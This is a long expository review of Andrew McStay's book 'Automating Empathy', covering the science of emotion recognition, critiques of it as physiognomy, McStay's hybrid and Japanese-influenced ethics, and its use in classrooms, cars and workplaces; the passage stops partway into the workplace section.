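# Andrew McStay's "Automating Empathy" and its hybrid ethics

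## What McStay means by automated empathy

*Automating Empathy* (2023) is a book by Andrew McStay about technologies that are said to sense how people feel and respond to it, such as cameras meant to detect boredom in a classroom, sensors meant to detect tiredness or anger in a driver, and software meant to detect emotion in a worker's voice. It is published by Oxford University Press and is free to read online. McStay is Professor of Technology and Society at Bangor University in Wales, where he directs the Emotional AI Lab, which studies the social effects of these technologies. In *New open access book*, his announcement of *Automating Empathy*, he says it builds on *Emotional AI: The Rise of Empathic Media* (2018), his earlier work on the industry.

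The publisher's table of contents lists an opening chapter, then four chapters on theory and ethics, which cover emotion, the charge of physiognomy, McStay's "hybrid" ethics and the importance of context, with Japan as the main comparison. The next five chapters cover applications in education, cars, work, brain–computer interfaces and the sale of emotion data. In the closing chapter, McStay argues that automated empathy must be inverted to work ethically.

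McStay uses "automated empathy" to cover what people in this field call affective computing, emotion AI and emotional AI, among other names. He calls it a "meta-label" in *Automated empathy in education* (2022), an essay published the year before the book. The label covers systems that identify, quantify, judge, respond to and interact with emotions, affective states, cognitive states, attention and intention. "Emotional AI" is too narrow for that list because tiredness, attention and the intentions that brain–computer interfaces try to detect are not emotions. Yet the same companies sell technology for sensing all of these, and the same worries apply.

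The word "empathy" entered English as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into", and McStay often writes "feel-into" to keep the old sense in view. He does not think the machines feel anything. *Automating empathy* (2023), a handbook chapter he wrote with Vian Bakir, separate from the book, describes technologies that simulate properties of cognitive empathy, the ability to work out another person's state without necessarily sharing it. Elsewhere McStay and Bakir call this weak empathy, because it comes without moral responsibility for the other person.

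### From sensor to action

In the education essay, McStay describes Affective AutoTutor, a tutoring program that Sidney D'Mello developed. It is a good example of automated empathy because one can follow the process from start to finish. The program first monitors the student's face and body with a camera and logs how the student interacts with it.

Software then has to turn the video into measurements. Most research tools do this with the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks any expression into 46 "action units", each tied to particular facial muscles. Version 8 of FaceReader, a widely used package, detects 20 of the 46, according to *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (2026).

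The software then labels the emotion by matching the active units to a stored pattern. For example, a raised inner brow, a lowered brow and lip corners pulled down together count as sadness, and stronger movement counts as stronger sadness. FaceReader chooses among six emotions and a neutral state, and it also scores valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how activated the person is). AutoTutor used labels that would be useful to a tutor, namely boredom, confusion and frustration.

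Finally, the system acts on the person. AutoTutor encouraged students through its own facial expressions and tone of voice. Intel's education branch has researched a classroom system that takes similar inputs (facial landmarks, head and body pose, keyboard and mouse use, and time taken over tasks) but uses them to record and predict each student's engagement during the session. A wrong guess would therefore go on a record, whereas with AutoTutor it would only give the student encouragement they didn't need.

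### Feeling into someone by reading the body

McStay opens the book with the history of the belief that one can feel into another person by reading the body and its expressions. *Automating Empathy* treats that premise as "epistemologically problematic" because outward signs do not supply the knowledge of inner life that the systems need to get from a measured signal to a label.

Critics call the faulty step from expression to emotion reverse inference. In an invented example, 50 people in a crowd of 1,000 are angry. Angry people scowl 60% of the time, and the others scowl 10% of the time because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. Then 30 people are scowling from anger and 95 for some other reason. Software that labels every scowl as anger will be wrong about three times in four, even though scowling is a sign of anger.

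On McStay's view of emotion, the inference is even harder. In *Hello Automated Empathy* (2021), an article for Technology and Society, he describes an emotion as a state produced by brain, body and environment together, which follows when a person judges that a situation bears on their concerns. A camera records the person's face but little of the situation and none of their concerns.

The idea has roots in two old practices. Physiognomy means judging character from lasting features, such as a weak chin or a high forehead, and pathognomy means reading a passing emotion from an expression, such as a frown or a grimace. Charles Darwin's *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872) turned scientific discussion of the face from physiognomy towards pathognomy, as Real Life's *Lying Eyes* recounts. Darwin took one of his illustrations from a photograph by the French neurologist Duchenne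 de Boulogne, whose catalogue of expressions, McStay notes, still informs computer vision. Nobody serious still asks whether a jawline reveals honesty, but a frown does sometimes reveal displeasure, and people still argue about how often and for whom.

McStay's second chapter is called "Hyperreal Emotion". The French theorist Jean Baudrillard used "hyperreal" for signs that no longer stand for anything beyond themselves. Hyperreal emotion is, similarly, a simplified model of emotion that people come to treat as emotion itself. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, sorted faces into happiness, sadness, neutral, anger, contempt, disgust, surprise and fear. A manager who sees "contempt" on a dashboard is seeing one of these eight labels, but may well treat the employee as a contemptuous person.

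McStay attributes a company's decision to keep to eight emotion words to expedience. Programmers can easily match facial movements to ready-made labels, and a universal account of emotion suits a firm that wants to sell one product everywhere. Microsoft's own researchers had published on the method's limits, but the company kept using it. The technique also fit the psychology well. *Labels and Emotions*, a history of how the two became connected, argues that both relied on facial images and emotion labels, and that machine learning then transformed the categories it took over.

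### The physiognomic critique

Many critics think all this revives a discredited science. *Artificial intelligence experts issue urgent warning against facial scanning* reports that researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned of "a reemergence of physiognomic ideas in affect recognition applications". In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) developed this concern into a legal programme. They define physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer or create hierarchies of a person's body composition, protected class status, perceived character, capabilities and future social outcomes from physical or behavioural characteristics. They argue that this logic is intrinsic to computer vision applied to people. They list emotion recognition among applications whose claims are "snake oil at best" and which predict no better than a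 random number generator or hand-coded scoring.

Their first recommendation is to abolish such systems. They also want lawmakers to declare them unfair and deceptive in themselves, prohibit them through biometric privacy law, and keep them out of places of public accommodation. They have little faith in procedural remedies such as transparency rules.

Stark and Hutson's definition does not mention passing emotion, but their objection applies when people use emotion readings to infer a person's faculties and prospects from the body. Software that registers a job applicant's smile is doing pathognomy. If it then rates her as a poor future employee, it is doing physiognomy, whether or not it read the smile correctly. The critique therefore seems strongest in hiring, schooling and policing, where a reading of someone's state easily becomes a judgment of the person.

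The other half of the critique is empirical and draws on psychology. Stark and Hutson cite *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett and colleagues, 2019) for the conclusion that one cannot judge emotion just by looking at a face. McStay cites the same review for the point that facial coding is especially poor with children, who are still learning to express emotion. The tradition they oppose holds that happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, anger and sadness each have a distinct expression that people everywhere recognise.

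Several kinds of evidence count against that tradition. Context and culture both change what a face means. In *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, Steward, Mewton and colleagues (2025) give the example of a child who makes sense of a parent's alarmed face partly from the parent's posture and partly from a nearby spider. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* (2026) reports that people in East Asian cultures are often markedly less accurate than Westerners at recognising the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust, and that a broad smile that suggests competence in the West may suggest naivety or incompetence in the East. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that even adults looking at perhaps the most standard set of photographs choose the expected label only about 80% of the time.

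Some of the older evidence for universality may also depend heavily on how psychologists asked the question. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) reviews studies that let people in indigenous communities name an expression freely instead of picking from a list. In those studies, people across cultures no longer agreed on the emotion, only on its valence and arousal. Recognizing those two can be enough to pick the expected word from a list. If "happiness" is the only clearly pleasant option, anyone who can tell that a face looks pleased will choose it.

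The dispute is not over, though. Some psychologists think people can recognise more than six expressions, others fewer. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* also suggests that a sensitive camera could catch what human eyes may miss, a possibility critics tend to overlook. It reports facial patterns linked to specific emotions that valence and arousal cannot explain. If that holds up, the limits of human face-reading do not settle what a machine could do.

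### How well current systems infer emotion

Software is now fairly good at reading facial movement. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025) reports that validation studies have found it reliable in comparison with trained human coders. The researchers still decline to infer feelings from its output and use it only to measure changes in how a face looks.

Putting the right name to an expression is harder. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested 20 models that handle both images and text on collections of facial images. Four, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, got more than 60% right overall. Some passed 70% on the easier collections, but the best got only about 50% on the harder ones. Training for the task helps. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025),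 a survey, reports that Emotion-LLaMA, a model tuned for emotion, scored 59% on a benchmark of film clips without training on that benchmark and 77% with it. In its weakest category, the model went from 0% to about 3%.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. But such tests measure agreement with annotators' judgments of what a face showed, and in film clips the face belongs to an actor. A model could get a perfect score and still be wrong about what every person in the pictures felt, which is close to what the phrase "hyperreal emotion" is meant to describe.

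Results are worse when researchers check them against what people say they feel. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), the facial module of a conversational agent matched users' own reports 23.8% of the time, where guessing would have scored 16.7%. The users mostly said they were happy, calm or attentive, but the module leaned heavily towards negative emotions. It returned "disgust" five of the eight times someone reported attention. The percentage is rough because there were so few cases, but the direction of the error is relevant to anyone who plans to point a camera at people working or studying.

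How well facial expressions match reported feelings also varies by emotion. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* (2026), software scored people's faces as they watched emotional videos, and they rated their feelings afterwards. Joy ratings correlated closely with positive expression scores in both sexes, but sadness ratings did not correlate significantly with negative scores in any group. The researchers suspect that sadness barely showed on the face during passive viewing, and that stronger material might bring it out. That is a fair defence of the software, but much everyday sadness also barely shows. Because people can misjudge or misstate their feelings in self-reports, none of these figures measures error precisely.

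### What McStay accepts, and what he thinks the critique misses

The book's third chapter is "Assessing the Physiognomic Critique", and the education essay gives McStay's view of that critique a year earlier. He accepts most of the critics' facts. He considers basic-emotion labelling a highly limited account of emotion, and reverse inference questionable. He also criticises the training data, because it matters who does the labelling and whose faces they label. He cites a 2018 study by Lauren Rhue, which found that leading systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ gave Black people disproportionately negative labels, notably anger, especially where the expression was ambiguous. When his own lab tried to examine how companies build these datasets, it ran into industrial secrecy.

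Still, McStay writes that the charge of pseudoscience "is not the core problem", because its obvious remedy is more surveillance. A company told that its system is unscientific because it ignores context can offer to collect that context, including the person's metabolism and history, regional norms about showing emotion, where they are, who else is present and, in a school, who is teaching. In *Hello Automated Empathy* he had accepted that more data of this sort would improve accuracy, though he expected problems across borders because even the list of basic emotions varies; the Japanese workplace analytics firm Empath, for example, includes sorrow.

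Part of the industry has since moved partly in this direction. The company Hume, whose chief executive, Alan Cowen, is an emotion scientist, acknowledges the limits of the old basic-emotion theories. In a guest post about Hume's collaboration with Anthropic, McStay and Bakir describe the company as still inferring inner states from outward signals, but "with greater precision and credibility".

McStay argues that making automated empathy more accurate would not answer the critique of its use in schools. Even with better methods, he says, it conflicts with "the need for mental and emotional reserve" on which human flourishing depends. A system that correctly detects a child's boredom is still detecting something the child did not choose to share. He is less worried about some other settings, and he thinks a game that processes bodily signals on the player's own device has a lot of promise.

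This works well against an objection that rests on accuracy alone. It is much weaker against Stark and Hutson, who reject the practice categorically as oppressive and unjust, so better accuracy would not change their view. McStay may also understate the accuracy objection. Scores barely above chance are a reason to keep a product away from people now, and a consumer protection agency can act on a false claim about what a product does without first settling what anyone owes a bored child. McStay differs from Stark and Hutson mainly over the remedy. They would rule out a whole category of technology, while he wants to judge each use by its purpose and setting, which requires an ethics that can tell good uses from bad ones. His hybrid approach, which starts from people's existing entanglement with technology, is an attempt to supply that ethics.

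## Hybrid ethics and how it was received

The entanglement McStay takes as his premise is easy to find in ordinary life. Someone who has worn a sleep tracker for a year may decide how rested she feels by looking at her score. The device already affects how she understands her own body, so it is a bit late to ask whether it should. One can still ask who designed the score, who else sees it, and whether she would be better off without it.

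If machines already help people to understand themselves and each other, the fact that a machine stands between a feeling and whoever reads it is a weak objection to automated empathy, since a telephone does that too. It matters more who gains from the arrangement and who can refuse it. McStay describes the book as pluralistic, drawing on philosophies suited to asking what is "collectively good for society", so one user's consent is presumably not enough to justify a use. For example, a driver may accept a camera in her car in return for cheaper insurance, but if enough drivers do the same, anyone who refuses starts to look like a bad risk to insurers.

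McStay can start from the premise that people are entangled with technology, but he needs further arguments to show that reforming a technology is better than refusing it. Governments banned leaded petrol, for example, even though people were thoroughly entangled with it.

Pluralism helps here because each of the usual theories leaves something out. A liberal theory built on consent protects the driver who refuses, but hardly addresses the pressure other people's choices put on her. Communitarians notice that pressure, but may be too ready to tell her to put up with the camera. Pragmatists such as William James and John Dewey treat moral rules as things people make and revise in particular settings. This view suits a technology that keeps changing, but makes it harder to condemn a practice that everyone nearby has come to accept. McStay drew on all three traditions in a 2021 journal article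 about emotional AI and Japanese philosophy, which shows in some detail how combining them affects particular judgements.

### Mental integrity and unnatural mediation

In their handbook chapter, also called *Automating Empathy*, McStay and Bakir name two grounds for criticising these systems, "mental integrity" and "unnatural mediation".

Mental integrity is a person's protection against unwanted intrusion into, or interference with, their mind. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists it beside physical integrity. A doctor who takes blood without asking wrongs the patient, even if the needle does no damage and the test result is correct. Similarly, reading someone's mood without asking can wrong them even if the reading is accurate.

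The idea also covers more than control over information. Suppose a shopping app works out from a woman's typing that she is feeling low, and offers her credit at that moment. The company may have stored nothing and told nobody, but it has used her mood to get round her judgement. It is hard to decide which influences should count. People influence each other's minds all day without asking, and if every unrequested influence counted, teaching and advertising would both be open to objection. The limit therefore depends heavily on the word "unwanted", but it is hard to object to an influence one doesn't know about.

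Unnatural mediation seems to be about distortion. In the 2021 article, McStay describes a Western line of criticism, which he thinks Martin Heidegger expressed best, that objects to extracting people's inner lives and representing them by unnatural or distorted means. Facial coding is an obvious target because it takes a few muscle movements out of a conversation and replaces them with a word.

The word "unnatural" fits awkwardly with a starting point of entanglement. If people already know their feelings partly through devices, there is no unmediated way of knowing them to compare against. The 2021 article even praises Japanese traditions for not drawing an absolute line between nature and artifice. The criticism still holds if "unnatural" means that the mediation loses whatever gave the expression its meaning, since one can check for that loss without a theory of what is natural.

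### Context, extraction and Japan

The fifth chapter of *Automating Empathy* is called "The Context Imperative: Extractivism, Japan, and Holism". "Extractivism" is a term from the politics of mining for an economy that takes raw material from a place and leaves the people there to deal with the consequences. Critics of the data industry apply it to firms that treat daily life as raw material. Holism is the view that one cannot understand a part without understanding the whole it belongs to.

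The two ideas limit each other. A school that gathers a pupil's history, location and friendships to interpret her frown gains context but also extracts more from her. The 2021 article suggests another way to respect context, which is to state the limits of what a machine takes into account alongside its judgement. A report might read "signs of boredom; nothing known about the child's day". This doesn't reduce the pupil's privacy any further, though a busy teacher may well ignore the caveat.

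McStay was interested in Japan partly because its official AI ethics seemed so familiar. Government principles covered dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability, and drew heavily on those of Europe and international bodies. McStay worried that engineers would treat borrowed principles as a compliance exercise. The legal scholar Hiroshi Miyashita had written that Japan had no philosophy of dignity to match Europe's and had adopted the idea with "Japanese spices". McStay took up the term and looked for more Japanese adaptations of this kind.

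McStay looked to the period that began with the Meiji Restoration of 1868, when Japan industrialised quickly and its thinkers read Western philosophy closely. Yukichi Fukuzawa argued for equality and personal rights, and blamed Confucian education for Japan's shortcomings. Nishi Amane, one of the first Japanese scholars to study social science abroad, brought back Auguste Comte's positivism and John Stuart Mill's utilitarianism. Watsuji Tetsurō objected to adopting such ideas because he thought Western ethics wrongly began with isolated egos. He located ethics in the "in-betweenness" of people, who are always both individual and social. Nishida Kitarō, who founded the Kyoto School of philosophy, drew on Buddhism to argue that understanding should begin from the whole, and compared moral reality to a work of art that nobody finishes.

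McStay's four spices are community, wholeness, sincerity and heart. Community comes mostly from Watsuji and wholeness from Nishida. McStay draws on Confucius, whose influence Fukuzawa wanted to remove, for sincerity, and on Shinto and Buddhist ideas about objects for heart. Fukuzawa and Nishi supply the liberal rights that the spices are meant to season.

### How the four ideas change a judgement

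Suppose a town installs cameras on a shopping street that estimate the crowd's mood without storing faces. Data protection law centers on personal data, so it may hardly apply if the system never singles anyone out. Someone reasoning from community would still treat the people of the street as an affected group. If the town sends more police whenever the estimated mood worsens, that affects everyone who lives there. McStay suggests that towns let residents reach local agreements about such systems, within the limits of the law.

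Wholeness means that a fair report includes the circumstances behind an emotion. "Crowd 30% angry" is incomplete if it doesn't mention that trains were cancelled. For decisions about individuals, McStay wants people to be able to challenge inaccurate data and also to have their wider situation acknowledged. If software correctly rates an employee as irritable in the week after her father's death, she has no error to contest, but she can still object that the rating leaves out her bereavement.

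McStay takes the idea of sincerity from a line of Confucius about not taking liberties or presuming "an intimacy with others". A company presumes such intimacy when its billboard detects that a passer-by is sad and offers her comfort. This would be rude even if the company were right about her mood and deleted the data at once. McStay also uses the line to counter the stereotype that only Westerners care about privacy. Sincerity is probably the most practical of the four ideas, since most people can tell when a stranger is being too familiar, while far fewer could say how a billboard should respect someone's dignity.

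The Japanese term *kokoro*, or heart, covers mind as well as feeling, and people in Japan often attribute it to humanoid robots. McStay does not argue that there are spirits in machines, and he sees a tension between animist belief and the commercial interests of the firms that design artificial personalities. But he thinks policy should take seriously the relationships people form with robots. White and Katsuno (2022), in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, describe a fitting example, LOVOT, a small, furry Japanese robot with roughly the weight and temperature of a human baby. It ranks people by how affectionately they treat it, and it records interactions in a diary that a parent, for example, can follow on a phone. Taking a child's attachment to LOVOT seriously would mean asking what happens to her when the company stops supporting the robot, and whether she knows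 that her cuddles are recorded, rather than just telling her that it is a mistake to love a machine.

LOVOT also shows that the four ideas can conflict, since heart is a reason to respect the bond between child and robot, while sincerity is a reason to distrust a company that engineered that bond. The 2021 article does not rank the ideas.

McStay himself raises the harder problem that neither Watsuji's nor Nishida's view fits easily with universal human rights. If values grow out of a community, then a community that gets used to emotion surveillance may seem to have made it right. McStay would keep the law in place and hope for an overlapping consensus, in which cultures support the same rights for their own reasons. He acknowledges the worry that shared norms are inadequate without shared justifications, but replies that the alternatives are no consensus at all or a fight to impose one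 belief system on everyone. This defence is reasonable, but it means that when a local agreement goes badly wrong, much of the protection comes from the liberal tradition that Watsuji's and Nishida's ideas were supposed to improve.

It is also unclear how Japanese these contrasts are. McStay rejects the stereotype of an individualist West and a collectivist East, and White and Katsuno give good reasons to do so. The psychologist Paul Ekman's model of six basic emotions, which critics associate with American software, also inspired the design of Japanese robots such as SoftBank's Pepper and Sony's AIBO. Japan does have a separate tradition called *kansei* engineering, which grew out of a programme that Mitsuo Nagamachi set up at Hiroshima University in 1970. It treats emotion as dependent on a person's dealings with objects and surroundings, much like McStay's holism. But its purpose is to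 turn consumers' feelings into product design, and one later researcher in the field wrote of an "absolute emotional bond between product and consumers". A holistic theory of emotion can evidently serve marketing, so McStay needs his criticism of extraction as much as his holism.

### Turning automated empathy round

The book's closing call for inversion comes in a chapter titled "Uncertainty for Good: Inverting Automated Empathy". In his summary of the book, McStay applies this call to the technology "and its deployment". The publisher's description mentions principles for a future in which the technology can "serve and do good", so inversion is a condition for using the technology rather than a way of abandoning it.

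Usually, the organisation that runs the sensor gets the reading and acts on it, and the person being measured may never see it. If this were reversed, the reading would go to that person, who would decide what it meant and whether to share it. The on-device game that McStay thinks is promising already works this way. Because his ethics is collective, a group could also benefit. For example, call-centre staff might pool stress readings that their employer cannot see and use them to argue for longer breaks.

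Uncertainty about what a person feels would also become useful. Companies usually treat it as a defect, which they hide behind a confident label or try to reduce by gathering more data, but nobody will remove it entirely. One way to use it is to let the wearer of a device interpret the data herself. If the device displays "your pulse has been high since noon" instead of "you are anxious", she may recognize that she is excited about something. Shown the second message, she may simply believe it.

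McStay presumably includes deployment because good design would not be enough. An employer can hand out wristbands that show readings only to the wearer, and then ask an employee at her annual review why she never mentioned her stress. The employer has the same power over her as before, even though the technology is properly inverted.

### A ban or case-by-case judgement

The strongest alternative to hybrid ethics is a general ban on emotion recognition, which is close to what Stark and Hutson want. One can support a ban without thinking that every use is harmful, because case-by-case judgement requires somebody to inspect each system, usually with information that the seller controls. McStay's own lab has run into that secrecy. Uses also change, so a camera that a carmaker fits to detect tired drivers could be detecting angry ones after a software update. If most uses are bad and regulators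 cannot reliably pick out the good ones, banning them all may do the least harm.

McStay wrote in Technology and Society that he did not think there was a yes or no answer, and that "it depends". He has kept to this view. The Emotional AI Lab's *Outputs* include a 2024 project report by Miyashita and ten others called *Can we live well with Emotional AI? It depends*. The Lab also thinks that how much inaccuracy matters depends on what the system is for and whom it affects.

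An inspector who is told "it depends" needs to know what it depends on. McStay's examples suggest four criteria: where the processing happens, whether the result reaches someone with power over the person, whether it feeds a judgement of the person's performance, and whether the person chose to share the state in question. By those criteria the game passes and classroom monitoring fails, and McStay firmly rejects the latter. LOVOT is a harder case. Its owners buy it willingly and it does not grade anyone's work, but it records a child's affection and lets an adult read the record. The criteria conflict here, and there is no rule for weighing them against each other.

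McStay could fairly reply that a ban also requires judging cases, because someone has to define what it covers. White and Katsuno mention wristbands from Empatica, the computer scientist Rosalind Picard's company, which use signals such as skin conductance and heart rate to measure anxiety and can also help detect epileptic seizures. Any sensible ban would allow the seizure alarm, but someone would then have to decide whether to allow a device that warns of panic attacks. Chatbots are harder still, because a program that responds suitably to a desperate message has in some sense recognised desperation. Even the EU's AI Act prohibits emotion recognition only in particular settings, with exceptions.

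Public opinion seems nearer to the ban. In the lab's 2020 UK-wide survey, which McStay reported in Technology and Society, 66% rejected emotion tracking outright for political advertising and 58% rejected it at work. The figures for schools, cars and interactive advertising were similar. If people thought everything depended on the use, one would expect a wider spread. But none of those cases looks much like the game, and in most of them an organisation tracks people largely for its own purposes. The survey is good evidence that people dislike that arrangement, but it gives little indication of how they would view a sensor that reports only to its owner.

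Shifting the burden of proof would resolve much of the dispute. A legislature could prohibit emotion recognition by default wherever an organisation has power over the person, and let developers argue for exceptions on grounds like McStay's. People who cannot easily refuse would have the clarity of a ban, while the game and the seizure alarm could still be allowed. McStay would give up little that he has defended. The right to mental integrity also gives him a reason to agree, because people shouldn't have to win an argument each time they rely on a right.

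Supporters of a full ban would still have a serious objection. Private and playful uses fund the technology's development and get people used to it, so the harmless uses may help bring about the harmful ones. Whether that happens is partly an empirical question, and it should matter more to an ethics of entanglement than to most others, because an ethics of entanglement starts from how technologies change their users. McStay also has some stake in the answer. According to the publisher's note on *Automating Empathy*, he helps write technical standards and acts as a "critical friend" to several start-ups. That work makes most sense if companies can make some of these products acceptable.

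### Reception

*Choice*, a magazine that academic librarians in the United States use to decide what to buy, gave *Automating Empathy* its "Essential" rating and recommended it to readers at all levels. The reviewer called the book "innovative and powerful" and praised it for both describing the technologies and assessing them. Oxford University Press quotes the review on its page for the book. A publisher's excerpt is unlikely to include criticism, and this one doesn't address whether hybrid ethics can settle a hard case.

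Other scholars have used McStay's wider work in more specific ways. White and Katsuno, writing the year before the book came out, started from his 2018 definition of artificial emotional intelligence and argued that it should allow for cultural differences in what people think emotions are. The book's Japanese chapter partly does this. Researchers studying the ethics of mental health chatbots have taken up his argument that any account of empathy broad enough to include a chatbot is deficient and possibly dangerous, because it leaves out how people depend on each other. Both debates concern ideas that hybrid ethics relies on, but neither tests the approach as a whole.

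## Classrooms, cars and workplaces

In the classrooms, cars and workplaces that *Automating Empathy* covers, the people being monitored usually don't decide whether the sensing happens. A pupil can't walk out of a lesson, an employee who refuses may risk her job, and EU law requires new cars to monitor drivers for drowsiness whether or not the buyer wants it. McStay still judges the three settings quite differently.

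### Classrooms

Companies that sell classroom systems promise every child what McStay calls "close and recorded attention", even as classes grow. In his education essay, McStay accepts that technology could help children whose schools are distant, overcrowded or short of good teachers, and that schools now try to teach perseverance and how to manage feelings alongside facts. But he doubts that watching children's faces is a good way to achieve these aims.

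The pandemic gave companies a new opportunity, because teachers on video calls miss much of what they would notice in a classroom. Intel and Classroom Technologies developed Class, a program that runs on top of Zoom and supposedly detects from students' faces whether they are bored, distracted or confused.

Some of McStay's best evidence comes from China, where schools have piloted such systems. He cites a 2021 report by the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, which found that pupils under Hanwang Education's Class Care System feigned interest to collect rewards. Neither pupils nor teachers liked the Chinese systems much, partly because of privacy and partly because teachers got little they could use. A teacher who learns from the software that attention fell at twenty past ten still doesn't know whether the topic was dull or she was explaining it badly.

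ARTICLE 19 campaigns on these issues, and pilots can't show how common feigning would be in ordinary use. But the problem is easy to believe, because it can arise without malice or faulty software. Once a score matters, pupils have a reason to make the expressions that raise it, so those expressions become worse evidence of attention. Software that read expressions more accurately would mostly reward better acting. McStay also worries that this habit would teach children to censor themselves and leave them feeling "always-on".

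He also doubts that the systems are valid, for the reasons raised in the scientific dispute over expressions. Several of his other objections would hold even if the classifier were perfect. Companies can use what they infer about pupils to train software for unrelated purposes, such as testing how people respond to advertisements. A school might later use the data to rank pupils socially. Data protection law also requires organisations to collect no more than they need, so somebody has to show that successful education needs this data at all. That last requirement seems to me the hardest for a seller to meet, because the systems give teachers so little they can act on that it is difficult to show they are useful, let alone necessary.

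Sellers often reply that they report only on the class as a whole. Lawyers can answer that the software must process each child's face for a fraction of a second before it averages the results. McStay prefers not to rest his case on that point, and argues that a group can have a right to privacy as well as its members. Pupils who know the teacher has a graph of the class's mood may indeed start performing for it together.

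McStay concludes that these technologies are "incommensurable with current and near future social values". In *Contribution to open access book* (2022), his announcement of the essay, he says the law should prohibit any labelling or processing of data about children's emotions, whether or not it counts as personal data. He is open to virtual reality that collects no bodily data, which might let pupils "feel into" a distant place or a period of history.

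This rule is much firmer than McStay's usual position, which is that the answer depends on the circumstances. The two are compatible because in a school nearly all the relevant circumstances support the same conclusion. But the rule is very broad. It would stop a child from using Affective AutoTutor, the program that responds to boredom with encouragement, even if the program kept no record. Read literally, it would also stop a teacher from noting that a pupil had been crying, which McStay surely doesn't intend.

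His appeal to current values is also weak, because companies are trying to change those values. He does better when he appeals to a child's need for emotional reserve, which won't disappear when parents get used to dashboards.

McStay is similarly inconsistent in his use of the United Nations' General Comment No. 25, guidance from 2021 on how children's rights apply online. His lab had submitted evidence on emotion data in schools and toys, and the final text treats emotion analytics as an interference with privacy and freedom of thought. But it also welcomes technology that strengthens engagement between teachers and pupils, which a seller could quote in support of emotion analytics. McStay answers that problems of method and discrimination rule out that reading, so here he relies on the kind of objection that better software might remove.

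### Cars

Companies have to persuade schools to buy attention monitors, whereas public policy supports driver monitors. The EU aims to end road deaths by 2050 under its Vision Zero policy, and a 2019 regulation requires new cars to warn drivers who are drowsy or distracted. Euro NCAP, the safety programme that gives cars star ratings, has required driver monitoring for five stars since 2020.

*In cars (are we really safest of all?)* (McStay and Urquhart, 2022), published the year before the book, reports experts' views on this technology. Between March and July 2020, McStay and Lachlan Urquhart, a technology law scholar at the University of Edinburgh, interviewed 13 people for about an hour each, in fields that included insurance, privacy, car ergonomics and emotional AI. Each sorted the transcripts into themes separately, and they then agreed on five: safety, data, context, trust and governance.

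Five of the 13 participants were helping to write an engineering standard on emulated empathy, and two more had founded or ran companies in the field. Nobody took part only as a driver. The study is therefore good evidence of how insiders think about the technology, and the doubts it records are more striking because insiders raised them.

A camera facing the driver can detect drowsiness, distraction, phone use and small movements of the face. Sensors in the wheel and seats can measure heart rate and breathing. Carmakers want some of this data for safety and some to adjust the cabin to the driver's mood.

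Gary Burnett, who studies the ergonomics of driving, gave perhaps the best reason for cars to sense more than a driver's tiredness. Some cars drive themselves until they run into a problem and then hand control back. If the person in the seat is asleep or panicking, the car should pull over instead. But Burnett warned that a system designed to cheer a driver up might distract her.

Others disagreed about whether detecting drivers' emotions was worth doing. Seth Grimes, a consultant on emotional AI, thought it was "dumb" to detect anger or drowsiness in order to prevent crashes, and called it "a solution that is trying to discover a market". Ken Bell, who was working on the standard, saw promise in cars that calm angry drivers and thought such systems were coming anyway. Karen Bennet, who has worked with carmakers and Uber, said she would love to see emotion recognition banned until it was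 good enough. She then said she did not support a ban, because the technology would keep developing anyway, and asked for proper measurements instead. McStay and Urquhart describe the general mood as "deep ambivalence".

### From a drowsy driver to an angry one

A drowsiness camera helps show what worried the experts. Suppose it watches the driver's eyelids, and if they stay shut too long, the car sounds a chime and deletes the images. This is about as harmless as sensing gets, since only the driver receives the result and it may save her life.

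The carmaker then adds a feature that suggests upbeat music when she starts to tire. McStay and Urquhart use this example to challenge the industry's assurance that cars are "sensing" and not storing. The images are gone, but a record may remain that the car suggested a lively song at 11.40 at night, from which anyone who knows how the feature works can infer that she was tired.

Next, an update lets the same camera look for anger, so that the car can play something soothing. The safety device has now become an emotion profiler, and the log has begun to look like a description of the driver's temperament. Closed eyes are dangerous whatever she feels, but a lowered brow matters only if it means anger, and it may just mean that the sun is low.

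Insurers would like to see that log. Duncan Minty, a consultant on insurance ethics, told McStay and Urquhart that insurers often price people in groups of, say, 10,000, so small errors about individuals hardly matter to them. They need better evidence when they reject a claim. Poor accuracy may therefore not be enough to keep emotion data off the market, because an insurer can make money from a crude signal even if the calm driver with a heavy brow pays too much.

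EU vehicle law tries to prevent this. The required safety systems must work in a closed loop, delete data immediately after processing and give third parties no access. But a music feature isn't a required safety system, and McStay and Urquhart warn that traces of emotion may remain in parts of the car unrelated to safety. There is also a reasonable argument for keeping some records. If a driver ignores three warnings that she is tired and then kills a cyclist, the cyclist's family will want to know, and under EU road safety policy, governments should have access to vehicle data when they determine liability.

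McStay and Urquhart argue that the EU should classify emotional AI in cars as high-risk, though they do not call for a ban. The classification would require companies to document their training data, manage known risks and allow for human oversight. They found the industry secretive, and one interviewee, the founder of the emotion-sensing company Sensum, called it "paranoid". They consider the lack of common standards and independent scrutiny a red flag in a product that lives depend on.

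Their verdict is sensible as far as it goes, but documentation alone wouldn't stop companies from going beyond tracking drivers' eyelids to detecting their anger. Bell usefully suggested asking whether a system benefits the person it senses or manipulates her for its owner's ends. The drowsiness chime passes that test, but the insurance log doesn't. Regulators could apply it by requiring a new assessment whenever a company uses a safety camera for another purpose.

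### Workplaces

According to McStay's summary, the book's chapter on work covers how employers assess bodies and voices, in physical workplaces and online, and how gig platforms gauge emotion through proxies.

The first kind resembles the classroom. Software can analyse a worker's tone on a call or her face in a video meeting, and wearable sensors can track heart rate, breathing and the skin's conductance, which rises with sweat. The growth of remote work has increased demand because managers can't see how people at home are getting on. Sellers can present this monitoring as support. Randy Soper, a data scientist whom McStay and Urquhart interviewed, thought such systems might coach people towards better decisions at work, as a kind of conscience.

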